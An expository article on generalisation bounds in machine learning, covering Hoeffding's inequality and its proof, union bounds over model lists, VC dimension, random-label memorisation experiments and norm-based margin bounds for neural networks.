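# Generalisation bounds from algorithmic stability and Hoeffding's inequality, and the search for dimension-free bounds in deep learning

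## What a generalisation bound says

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Low error on the training data is easy to get, since a program that stores its examples and looks up the answers makes no mistakes on them. People want low error on new data, which they cannot measure beforehand. They can calculate the bound from things they do know, such as the number of training examples and some property of the models or of the training procedure.

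Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundations of the classical theory around 1970, but it fits large neural networks badly. These networks can have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and can memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new data. Bounds that grow with the number of parameters are too large to be useful for such networks, so theorists look for bounds that do not depend on that number.

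### Loss, risk and the gap

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who wants to use a student's average homework grade, from 0 to 100, to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher has a *training set* of last year's records, with a grade and an exam result for each student, and n is the number of examples in it. Suppose n is 200. The model is a threshold, and the teacher predicts a pass for grades above it and a fail for grades below it. Training means choosing the threshold.

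A *loss* is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For yes-or-no questions, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A loss can also reflect what each mistake costs, as in Seldin's fire-alarm example, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000. The theorems mostly need losses to lie between 0 and some known maximum M, the *loss range*, which is 1 for the teacher and 3,000,000 for the fire alarm.

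Say the teacher settles on a threshold of 55, which gives the wrong answer for 12 of the 200 students. The average loss on the training set, 12/200 or 0.06, is the *empirical risk*. The *population risk*, R, is the average loss on fresh students from the same source. Suppose it is 0.09. The *generalisation gap* is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = R - \hat{R} = 0.09 - 0.06 = 0.03,$$

where $\hat{R}$ stands for the empirical risk.

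The teacher can compute the 0.06 but not the 0.09. The first figure also tends to be too low, because the teacher chose the threshold that suited these 200 students. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the problem by when the classifier is chosen. If someone fixes a classifier before seeing the data, its training error is an average of independent quantities, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such an average is far from its expected value. A learning algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the data, so it uses the same data to fit the model and to evaluate it. The extreme case is a rule that copies the answer of the most similar past student. Its empirical risk is zero unless identical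 records have different answers, so its gap equals its population risk.

For the threshold rule there is a simple bound. There are 101 whole-number thresholds from 0 to 100, and Hoeffding's inequality combined with that count gives

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(101/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the *failure probability*, the share of possible training sets on which the inequality may fail. With δ = 0.05 and n = 200 the square root comes to 0.14, so the teacher can put the population risk at no more than 0.20.

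The true gap in this example is 0.03, well under the bound of 0.14, as is normal. A bound guarantees that the gap is small if some condition holds. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) stress in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that the converse does not follow, so a model can have a tiny gap while violating every condition that would guarantee one. A large bound is therefore not evidence of a large gap.

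The bound can still be worthless. If the teacher had records for only three students, the square root would come to 1.13. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1, and the teacher would learn nothing from the bound. A bound no smaller than the loss range is called *vacuous*. A bound that isn't vacuous can also be useless. If half of all students pass, a guarantee that the rule is wrong at most half the time only ensures that it does no worse than a coin toss.

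### Independent draws from one distribution

These bounds assume that every training example and every future example is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". For the teacher, this means that last year's and next year's students come from the same unchanging pool, and that one student's record carries no information about another's.

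Either half of this assumption can fail. If students copy homework from each other, 200 records hold less information than 200 separate ones. If a new examiner sets a harder exam, future students come from a different distribution. The ceiling of 0.20 then still applies to the old exam but does not limit errors on the new one. Standard bounds from Hoeffding's inequality or from stability do not cover data from a different distribution. Zhao explains that a guarantee under such a shift requires a separate term for the shift.

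In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) argue that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption even in principle, because the distribution is a theoretical construct and we only ever have a finite sample. They prefer to start from an inequality without probability, in which the loss on new data is at most the loss on old data plus a measure of how dissimilar the two are. Statistical assumptions can then enter at the end, as one possible reason to expect the dissimilarity to be small. The standard theorems remain true because they are conditional on the i.i.d. assumption. But their failure probability δ covers only unlucky draws from the assumed distribution, not the chance that the assumption is wrong.

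### The average gap and the gap on one training set

A different batch of 200 students would have given the teacher a different threshold and a different gap. A theorem can bound either the average gap over all training sets the distribution might have produced, or the gap on nearly every one.

The average gap is easier to handle mathematically, but it can hide large gaps on some training sets. Suppose 95% of training sets give a gap of 0.01 and the other 5% give a gap of 0.50. The average gap is about 0.035. A bound of 0.035 on the average would be correct and nearly exact, but one training set in twenty would still produce a rule far worse than it looked. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel. If half of the training sets give +0.3 and half give −0.3, the average is zero.

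A high-probability bound, like the teacher's 0.14, takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most some value". The probability is over the random draw of the training set. Once the teacher has the records and the rule, the gap is a fixed number, and nothing in the records shows whether they are among the at most 5% of training sets for which the gap exceeds the bound. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, cutting the failure probability a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, raises the teacher's bound only from 0.14 to 0.17.

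Many training procedures also make random choices, such as the order in which they visit the examples. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of guarantee in *Generalization Bounds* (2025). The first averages over both the data and the algorithm's random choices. The second holds for almost every training set but averages over the algorithm's choices. The third, which they call single-draw, is the most demanding and holds for almost every combination of training set and training run. It is the closest match to deep learning, where people usually train one network once and then use it.

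A theorem that holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" may still bound the expected gap, so a reader has to check the left side of the inequality. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) prove such a theorem in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*. The theorem needs the probability because they estimate the bound from one observed dataset.

### Bounds about a class and bounds about an algorithm

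The *hypothesis class* is the set of all models that the learning procedure could return. For the teacher it has 101 members. For a neural network it is usually the infinite set of all possible weight settings in one architecture.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of why the size of the class matters. The example uses functions that turn one of the numbers 0 to 18 into another, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The task is to predict where 0 goes after observing that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Only one of the 361 straight-line functions fits these observations, and it sends 0 to 0. Of the 130,321 cubic polynomials, nineteen fit, one for each possible value at 0. A cubic's perfect fit is therefore no reason to trust its prediction, because cubics can fit any three observations.

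*Uniform convergence* formalises this intuition. A class of models has this property if, given enough training examples and whatever the data distribution, the empirical risk and the population risk are close for every model in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The teacher's 0.14 is a bound of this type. It holds for a threshold of 55 and also for a threshold of 3, which would be a poor rule with a high training error. Because the bound holds for every threshold, it applies however the teacher chose one.

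Because the bound is so general, it has to be large enough for the worst-behaved model in the class, including models that no sensible training run would produce. The possible weight settings of a large network include some that memorise noise, and *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes uniform bounds over all of these settings as vacuous in deep learning. Hellström and colleagues similarly argue that some networks and some data distributions generalise badly, while natural data and the usual training algorithms do well, and that a guarantee covering every case cannot distinguish between them.

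The alternative is to prove something about the training algorithm. Kawaguchi and colleagues present the two approaches as different ways around the same obstacle, which is that the model depends on the data used to evaluate it. The class-based approach replaces the trained model with the worst one in the class. The *algorithmic stability* approach measures how much the trained model's loss can change when a single training example changes. If the loss changes very little, the model does not depend heavily on any one example, and its training error is a reasonable estimate of its error on new data. Models that the algorithm never returns no longer affect the bound, but the guarantee covers only that algorithm, so each training procedure needs its own stability proof.

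### What "dimension-free" leaves in

A bound is *dimension-free* if d, the number of parameters in the model, does not appear in it. Other quantities in the bound may still be huge or grow with d.

One such quantity is the size of the weights. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) discusses an earlier bound that does not depend explicitly on the network's width or depth. It contains instead the product, over all layers, of the squared Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the sum of its squared entries). This product can still grow exponentially with depth. If each matrix passes signals along r independent directions without stretching them, its squared norm is r, so the product over L layers is r^L, and the number of training examples needed grows in the same way. With ten directions and ten layers, that is a factor of ten billion.

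Another is the steepness of the loss, the *Lipschitz constant* G, which is the largest slope of the loss as a function of the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by many small steps, each against the slope of the loss on one randomly chosen example. For smooth convex losses, those shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 a bound on the average gap that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker recover, up to a constant factor, by their own method:

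$$\text{average gap} \le \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

where α_t is the size of step t and T is the number of steps. There is no d in it. With 50,000 examples and step sizes that add up to 100, the right-hand side is 0.004 if G is 1. If G is 100 it is 40, which is vacuous for any loss between 0 and 1. Nor is G always independent of the dimension. In a linear model whose d input features each lie between −1 and 1, the slope can grow like the square root of d, and then G² brings d straight back.

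A dimension-free bound is therefore promising, but how useful it is for a particular network depends on the values of the remaining constants.

### What people use bounds for

Kawaguchi and colleagues list three practical roles for generalisation theory. It can provide guarantees on the population risk, which is what a user of the model cares about. It can guarantee that the generalisation gap is small for a given training set, or that the gap shrinks to zero as the training set grows. It can also provide insights that guide the search over model classes.

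Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning theory fills the gap role for small hypothesis classes but has much more trouble with the other two roles. Their number puzzle shows why. The straight lines form a small class, so a line's training error is a fair guide to its error on new inputs. Another class of 361 functions, made of cubics with their two leading terms held fixed, is just as small but predicts something quite different at 0. If the truth lies in one class and the learner searches the other, the training error and the error on new inputs are both large, even though the gap between them stays small. The theory gives a reason to prefer a small class, but no reason to choose one small class over another. If the training error turns out to be low, adding it to the bound on the gap gives a guarantee of performance on new inputs. But nobody can guarantee a low training error in advance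 without assuming something about the problem.

An easier way to certify a finished model is to hold back some data and measure the gap directly. The Princeton course notes *Basics of generalization theory* make this point and say that the purpose of the theory is to explain how architecture, algorithm and data produce good generalisation. For that purpose, a loose bound might still be useful. A bound of 40 on an error rate certifies nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1, but it might help guide design if it falls when the true gap falls, so that it ranks two training methods correctly. Only experiments on real models can check whether it does.

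## Hoeffding's inequality for fixed and trained models

Held-out data gives a good estimate of a model's error because the average of many independent, bounded quantities is rarely far from its expected value. Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) gives an upper bound on the probability of a large deviation. The inequality applies to any model fixed before the data is drawn. Much of generalisation theory is an attempt to prove a similar bound for a model evaluated on the data it was trained on.

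### The inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random variables, where each Xᵢ always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let Sₙ be their sum. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* has the general form, for any u > 0:

$$P\big(S_n - E[S_n] \ge u\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2u^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

P is a probability and E an expected value. The variables need not share a distribution or a range. If they all lie between 0 and M, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/M²).

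For 100 flips of a fair coin, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 0.135 for 60 or more heads, about five times the true probability of 0.028. The bound falls very fast as n grows, and for 600 or more heads in 1,000 flips it is about two in a billion. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that nobody improved on the 1963 results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors.

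### The proof

Suppose we fix a model before seeing the data. Let ℓᵢ be its loss on example i, and let Dᵢ = R − ℓᵢ, where R is the population risk. The average of the Dᵢ is then the population risk minus the average loss on the n examples, which is the quantity we want to bound. Each Dᵢ has an expected value of zero, because the expected loss on a fresh example is R. Since the loss lies between 0 and M, each Dᵢ lies between R − M and R, an interval of width M.

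The proof starts by exponentiating. For any positive number s,

$$P\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i \ge \varepsilon\Big) = P\big(e^{s\sum_i D_i} \ge e^{sn\varepsilon}\big) \le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,E\big[e^{s\sum_i D_i}\big] = e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{i} E\big[e^{sD_i}\big].$$

The middle inequality is Markov's, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean 1 can reach 40 at most one time in 40. The last equality requires independence, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. Squaring instead of exponentiating would give Chebyshev's inequality, which is much weaker far from the average. With 10,000 examples and M = 1, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of at least 0.03 in either direction by 0.028, while Hoeffding's bounds it by about 0.00000003.

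What remains is a ceiling on each factor E[e^{sDᵢ}], the *exponential moment* of Dᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma supplies it:

$$E\big[e^{sD_i}\big] \le e^{s^2M^2/8}.$$

The proof in *Basic Concentration Inequalities* uses the shape of the exponential curve. The curve bends upwards, so between any two points it lies below the straight line that joins them. Replacing the curve by the line between the two ends of the interval can only raise the expected value. The result is what we would get from a loss that takes only its extreme values, 0 with probability p = 1 − R/M and M otherwise. Writing λ for sM,

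$$E\big[e^{sD_i}\big] \le p\,e^{\lambda(1-p)} + (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda p}.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is H(λ) = −λp + ln(1 − p + pe^λ). At λ = 0, both H and its slope are zero. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = pe^λ/(1 − p + pe^λ). Since q lies between 0 and 1, the second derivative is at most 1/4, so H(λ) ≤ λ²/8 by Taylor's theorem. Substituting sM for λ gives the lemma.

Substituting the lemma into the product gives a bound of exp(−snε + ns²M²/8). This holds for every positive s, so we can choose the value that minimises it, s = 4ε/M², which makes the exponent −2nε²/M², as claimed. The choice of s matters because at twice this value the exponent is zero and the bound is 1.

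The proof uses the range M only in the lemma. Kakade's *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* states the last step for sub-Gaussian variables, which are those whose exponential moment has an upper bound of this form, even if the variables themselves are unbounded.

### Testing a finished model on held-out data

The same argument with −Dᵢ in place of Dᵢ limits deviations in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives 2exp(−2nε²/M²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the held-out-test bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

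$$|R - \hat{R}_{\text{test}}| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the left-hand side compares the population risk with the average loss on n test examples that played no part in training.

For a classifier with 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. If the classifier gets 3% of the test examples wrong, its population risk is between 1.6% and 4.4% with 95% confidence. If its training error was 1%, its generalisation gap is between 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points at the same confidence level.

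The proof treats a model only as a rule that turns an example into a loss between 0 and M, so the number of parameters never appears. The bound is therefore dimension-free, with no hidden constants except M. The figure of 0.0136 is the same for the teacher's threshold and for a network with a trillion weights, regardless of how the network was trained or whether the training went well.

A large M can make the bound loose, though. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, M is 3,000,000 kroner, so 10,000 test cases determine the average cost only to within about 41,000 kroner, some twenty times the cost of a false alarm. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples, and measuring an error rate to within 0.001 at the same δ takes about 1.8 million.

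Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary for accurate models. A loss that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is small when p is small. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, whatever p is. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. For a classifier with a true error rate of 1%, 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, it limits how far the test error falls below the true error to about 0.0026, compared with 0.0122 for the one-sided Hoeffding bound. The difference is greatest for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the test set. A classifier with true error rate p does this with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 0.05 once p passes about 0.0003, so we can put the true error rate below that value with 95% confidence.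 The one-sided Hoeffding bound gives only 0.0122, which is about 40 times higher.

Loper and Regier (2025), in *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables*, compute a bound by solving a small two-variable optimisation problem. In their simulations, it is often substantially tighter than Hoeffding's. The bound requires the expected value of the sum, which a tester does not know, but a tester could try candidate values of R one at a time and discard those that make the observed test error too improbable.

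### Why the proof fails on the training data

Now suppose the 10,000 examples are the training set. Each input is a random 100-digit number, and its label, 0 or 1, is the result of a fair coin flip. The learning procedure stores all 10,000 pairs in a lookup table. The table returns the stored label for a stored input and 0 for any other input.

The training error is zero. New inputs almost never match stored ones, so the table's accuracy on new data is 50%, the same as chance. Putting the training error into the held-out formula gives an upper bound of 0.0136 on the population risk, which is actually 0.5. This bound fails on every training set, although the formula allows for failure on only one in twenty.

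Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative quantity, so that step of the proof is valid. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, traces the error to the use of independence. The trained model depends on all the examples, so its loss on one depends on the others, and the expected value of the product generally no longer factors.

The lookup table breaks a different condition, the requirement in Hoeffding's lemma that Dᵢ average zero. Its loss on every training example is always 0, so every Dᵢ is always 0.5. Constants are independent of each other, so the product still splits. But with the value of s that the proof would choose, about 0.054, the lemma would limit the product of all 10,000 factors to 40, while the actual product is about e^272.

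For a trained model, the expected value of Dᵢ is no longer zero. If the training procedure treats all its examples alike, this expected value equals the average generalisation gap. Stability arguments bound this average, and McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent data, can then bound how far the gap on one training set is likely to be from the average.

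Bousquet and colleagues describe the failure in terms of misleading samples. For any one fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that all but a few samples are representative, but the misleading samples differ from function to function. A lookup table written down in advance would have a 2^−10,000 chance of getting all 10,000 fresh coin flips right. Whatever the sample, though, training produces the table for which that sample is misleading. Bousquet and colleagues' own example is more extreme. Their function matches the label on every training input and gives the wrong answer everywhere else, so its training error is 0 and its population risk is 1.

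### Choosing among models fixed in advance

People often break the held-out condition more mildly, by using the held-out data to choose a model. They train 1,000 versions with different settings, test them all on the same 10,000 held-out examples and keep the one with the lowest error. That model's test error will tend to be lower than its true error, because it was chosen partly for its luck on those examples. But all 1,000 models were trained before anyone looked at the held-out data, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each of them separately.

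The *union bound* combines these separate guarantees. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are K models and each one's bound fails with probability at most δ/K, the chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/K in the held-out formula gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all K models at once,

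$$|R - \hat{R}| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the bound holds for all K models at once, it holds for the selected model, however it was chosen. For K = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2K/δ) = ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6 and the bound is 0.023. This is 1.7 times the bound of 0.0136 for a single model. The teacher's bound with 101 thresholds is the one-sided version, with K in place of 2K.

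The models can be of any size here too. The course notes *Generalization* (2024) give the example of taking 100 randomly initialised neural networks and, instead of training them, picking the one that best fits the training data. With 10,000 examples, the chosen network's population risk is within 0.0204 of its training error at δ = 0.05, even though the same data were used to choose and evaluate it. The bound applies because the candidates were fixed before the data arrived.

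The number of models enters the bound only through a logarithm because Hoeffding's probabilities shrink exponentially. To cover K models with the same overall confidence, the bound must be K times less likely to fail for each one. Since the chance of failure is 2exp(−2nε²/M²), this means increasing 2nε²/M² by ln K, which takes more data. For an error rate, a bound of 0.01 at δ = 0.05 takes about 18,400 examples for one model, 53,000 for a thousand and 87,500 for a million, so each factor of a thousand adds about 34,500.

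NYU Tandon's *PAC learning primer and error bounds* (2022) notes that the number of examples needed grows like the logarithm of K, which is roughly the number of bits needed to name one model on the list. A thousand models need about ten bits, so choosing one of them can carry at most ten bits of information about the data into the model, which is too little to memorise 10,000 coin flips. Leaving δ aside, the bound for an error rate is below 1 only if naming a model takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 35 examples per bit.

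The lookup table far exceeds that limit. Storing its 10,000 entries, each a 100-digit number and a label, takes about 3.3 million bits, or 333 per example. The union bound over all such tables is nearly 11, which is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. A vacuous bound is appropriate here because the procedure learns nothing. The next section counts bits the same way for the weights of a neural network.

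The bound also guarantees something about the quality of the choice. An *empirical risk minimiser* (ERM) is an algorithm that returns a model with the lowest training loss in its class. Its choice can be worse than the best model in the class only if the chosen model looked better than it is, or the best one looked worse than it is. Sutherland's proof therefore has to rule out only K + 1 events: each of the K models looking too good, and the best one looking too bad. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population risk of the chosen model exceeds that of the best by at most

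$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((K+1)/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

which is 0.045 for the thousand candidates. Bousquet and colleagues describe the trade-off that follows. A longer list may contain a better best model, but it also makes this allowance larger.

The union bound is loose when the models resemble each other, because it adds up their failure probabilities as if no two models ever failed on the same sample. The teacher's thresholds of 54 and 55 disagree only about students who scored exactly 55, so a sample that is misleading for one is nearly always misleading for the other, yet the bound adds both probabilities in full. The shares of δ also don't have to be equal, and some computable bounds for real networks give larger shares to models that researchers expect training to find.

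### Two-layer networks with and without fresh data

*Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (Nguwi and Privault, 2026) shows how much depends on whether the test data are fresh. It studies networks with one hidden layer, trained by SGD with a penalty on large weights. The losses, such as the absolute error, have no fixed maximum, so there is no M to put into Hoeffding's inequality. But if the inputs and the correct outputs have length at most 1, the loss cannot exceed 1 + ‖V‖‖W‖, where V and W are the two weight matrices and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This bound is fixed once training has ended, so it can be used as M.

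Nguwi and Privault want a bound that they can compute before training, so they also limit how large the weights can become in T steps. For test data independent of the training data, they show that the average size of the difference between population risk and test error is at most

$$(1 + C)\,\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The rate is n^(−1/2), as in the held-out-test bound, and doesn't depend on any dimension, but the constant C does. If only the first layer is trained, C contains the square root of the input dimension. If both layers are trained, C contains the sum of the input dimension and the number of hidden neurons, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with T when the step size is constant. With the simulation settings (300 steps of size 0.01 and a penalty of 0.1), that factor is about 216, and after 600 steps it would be about 47,000. The bound for two trained layers isn't dimension-free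 in the sense used here, since adding neurons makes it larger.

Nguwi and Privault simulated networks with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons on between 250 and 5,000 examples, repeating each run 20 times. The measured difference shrank like n^(−0.51) when one layer was trained and n^(−0.54) when both were, close to the predicted n^(−0.5). The bounds were much too large. On the plots, the measured differences stay at or below about 0.02, while the scale for the bound runs to 1.4 with one trained layer and to 1,600 with two. A bound computed before training has to allow for the largest weights that training might produce.

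Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies when the evaluation data may be the training data, so Nguwi and Privault use the *Wasserstein distance* instead. This is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn the training sample into the true distribution. If there is a limit to how steeply a model's loss changes as the example changes, its average over the sample and its average over the distribution differ by at most that limit times the Wasserstein distance. This bound holds for all such models at once, so it applies to whichever one training picks.

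Because a sample fills a high-dimensional space very slowly, the bound shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the input and the output. For the simulated networks, these dimensions sum to 101. Going from one example to 10,000 therefore reduces the bound by only 9%, and halving it would take 2^101 times as many examples, compared with four times as many in the independent case. Nguwi and Privault say that these bounds are not sharp, and for that reason present no simulations of them. The slow rate may therefore come from the method of proof, and is not evidence that the gap of a trained network shrinks this slowly.

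## Why parameter counts and weight norms give poor bounds for large networks

The union bound needs a finite list of models, fixed before the data arrives. A computer stores each weight of a neural network in a fixed number of bits, not as an arbitrary real number, so, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) notes, every network that people train and deploy belongs to a finite class, given its architecture. The bound from the previous section applies to all of these networks, but it is useless for large ones.

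### Counting the possible weights

Take a network with a million 32-bit weights, trained on 50,000 images. The weights occupy 32 million bits, so the class has K = 2^32,000,000 members and ln K is about 22.2 million. The union bound on the generalisation gap is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{100{,}000}}\approx 14.9,$$

and the failure probability δ adds nothing visible at this scale. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Although K enters only through its logarithm, this class is too large even for that. Getting the bound down to 1 would take 11 million examples, and getting it down to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion.

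Using fewer bits per weight doesn't lower the bound enough, since it is 7.4 with 8 bits and 2.6 with one. Having no training errors doesn't help either. In that case, Zhao explains, the proof only has to rule out that a bad model got every example right by luck. A model with error rate ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), so the union bound puts the population risk below ln(K/δ)/n. This bound shrinks faster than the square-root bound as n grows, but for this network it is 444.

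Counting bits also makes the bound worse when weights have more decimal places, although nobody expects the extra precision to hurt generalisation. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, avoids this by measuring what the models can do instead of how many there are. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The teacher's thresholds have VC dimension 1, even if the threshold can be any real number. The teacher can pass or fail any one student by choosing the threshold, but no threshold passes the student with the lower of two grades and fails the other. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound on the gap for a class of VC dimension v is √(v/n), so v takes the place of ln K.

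Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with d weights in L layers is of order dL log d. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a million weights in ten layers, this is on the order of a hundred million, compared with 50,000 examples. The networks in their proof that the VC dimension can get this large store labels in the binary digits of the weights and read them out in later layers. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that such constructions require very precise weights. With B bits per weight, the VC dimension is at most of order dB + d log d. For a million 32-bit weights, this is in the tens of millions, similar to the 32 million bits in the weights.

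These bounds also grow with network size even when larger networks generalise better. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Test error kept falling as width increased, even after the networks were large enough to fit every training image. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, report the same pattern for depth. From a 20-layer to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the VC estimate rose about fortyfold, while the gap between test and training error fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points, so a bound built on that estimate would rank the two networks in the wrong order.

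### Networks that memorise random labels

Parameter counts may overstate what a network can do in practice if training explores only a small part of the possible weights. To test this, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of image datasets with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Because random labels have nothing to do with the images, no method can predict the labels of new images better than chance.

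The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small version of Inception, a network that slides learned filters over the image, with and without batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers). They also used a small AlexNet (an older filter-based design) and two fully connected networks with 512 units in each hidden layer. All had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. The accuracies below, in percent, come from runs without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

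| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
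| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Networks could also fit random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% accuracy on test images.

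Zhang and colleagues also altered the images. They shuffled the pixels of every image with the same permutation, shuffled each image with its own permutation, and replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still fitted the training set each time. The networks began to fit noise images sooner than random labels on real images, possibly because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same class. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew, so the networks were still learning from the intact labels while memorising the random ones.

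Regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages complicated solutions, does not explain the difference between the columns. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet with random labels, the large network reached 91% training accuracy even with regularisation. AlexNet was an exception and failed to fit random labels under the weight penalty.

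A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, n and δ has the same value for both experiments, because they use the same class and number of examples. On random labels, Inception's training error is 0 and its test error is 0.90, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least about 0.90, unless the training set was an unlucky draw. The bound must then also be at least about 0.90 for the true labels, where the gap between training and test error is 0.14.

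*Rademacher complexity*, a refinement of the VC dimension, has the same problem. It measures how closely the best model in the class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the actual training inputs, averaged over those labels. It depends on the inputs but not on their true labels. If the class can fit any random labels, its Rademacher complexity is 1, and the bound on the gap for a two-class problem is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the objection to uniform stability, which a later section covers.

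*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the reply that networks have a simple *effective* class, made up of the models that training can reach. If so, the gap between training and test error would be small on random labels too. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also have to be high, but it is close to zero.

Memorising is easy for a network with more weights than examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with p features each. The construction first projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. It then gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before that input and stays on for all inputs further along. Going from left to right, we can choose each unit's output weight to make the prediction at its own input correct without changing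 the predictions at earlier inputs. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images that Zhang and colleagues used, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as their Inception network has.

### Bounds from the norms of the trained weights

The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds computed from the trained weights. The two trained Inception networks come from the same class but have different weights, so such a bound can be small for one and large for the other. The best-known bound of this kind appears in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017).

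It uses the *margin* of an example, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means a confident correct answer. For ReLU networks the bound has the form

$$R \le \hat{R}_\theta + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{B\,C\ln w}{\theta\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right), \qquad C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L} s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

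Here R is the error rate on new data, and R̂_θ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most θ. B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, w is the width of the widest layer, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The *spectral norm* s_i is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer i can stretch a vector. b_i is the distance from that matrix to a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the zero matrix, measured by adding up the lengths of the rows of their difference.

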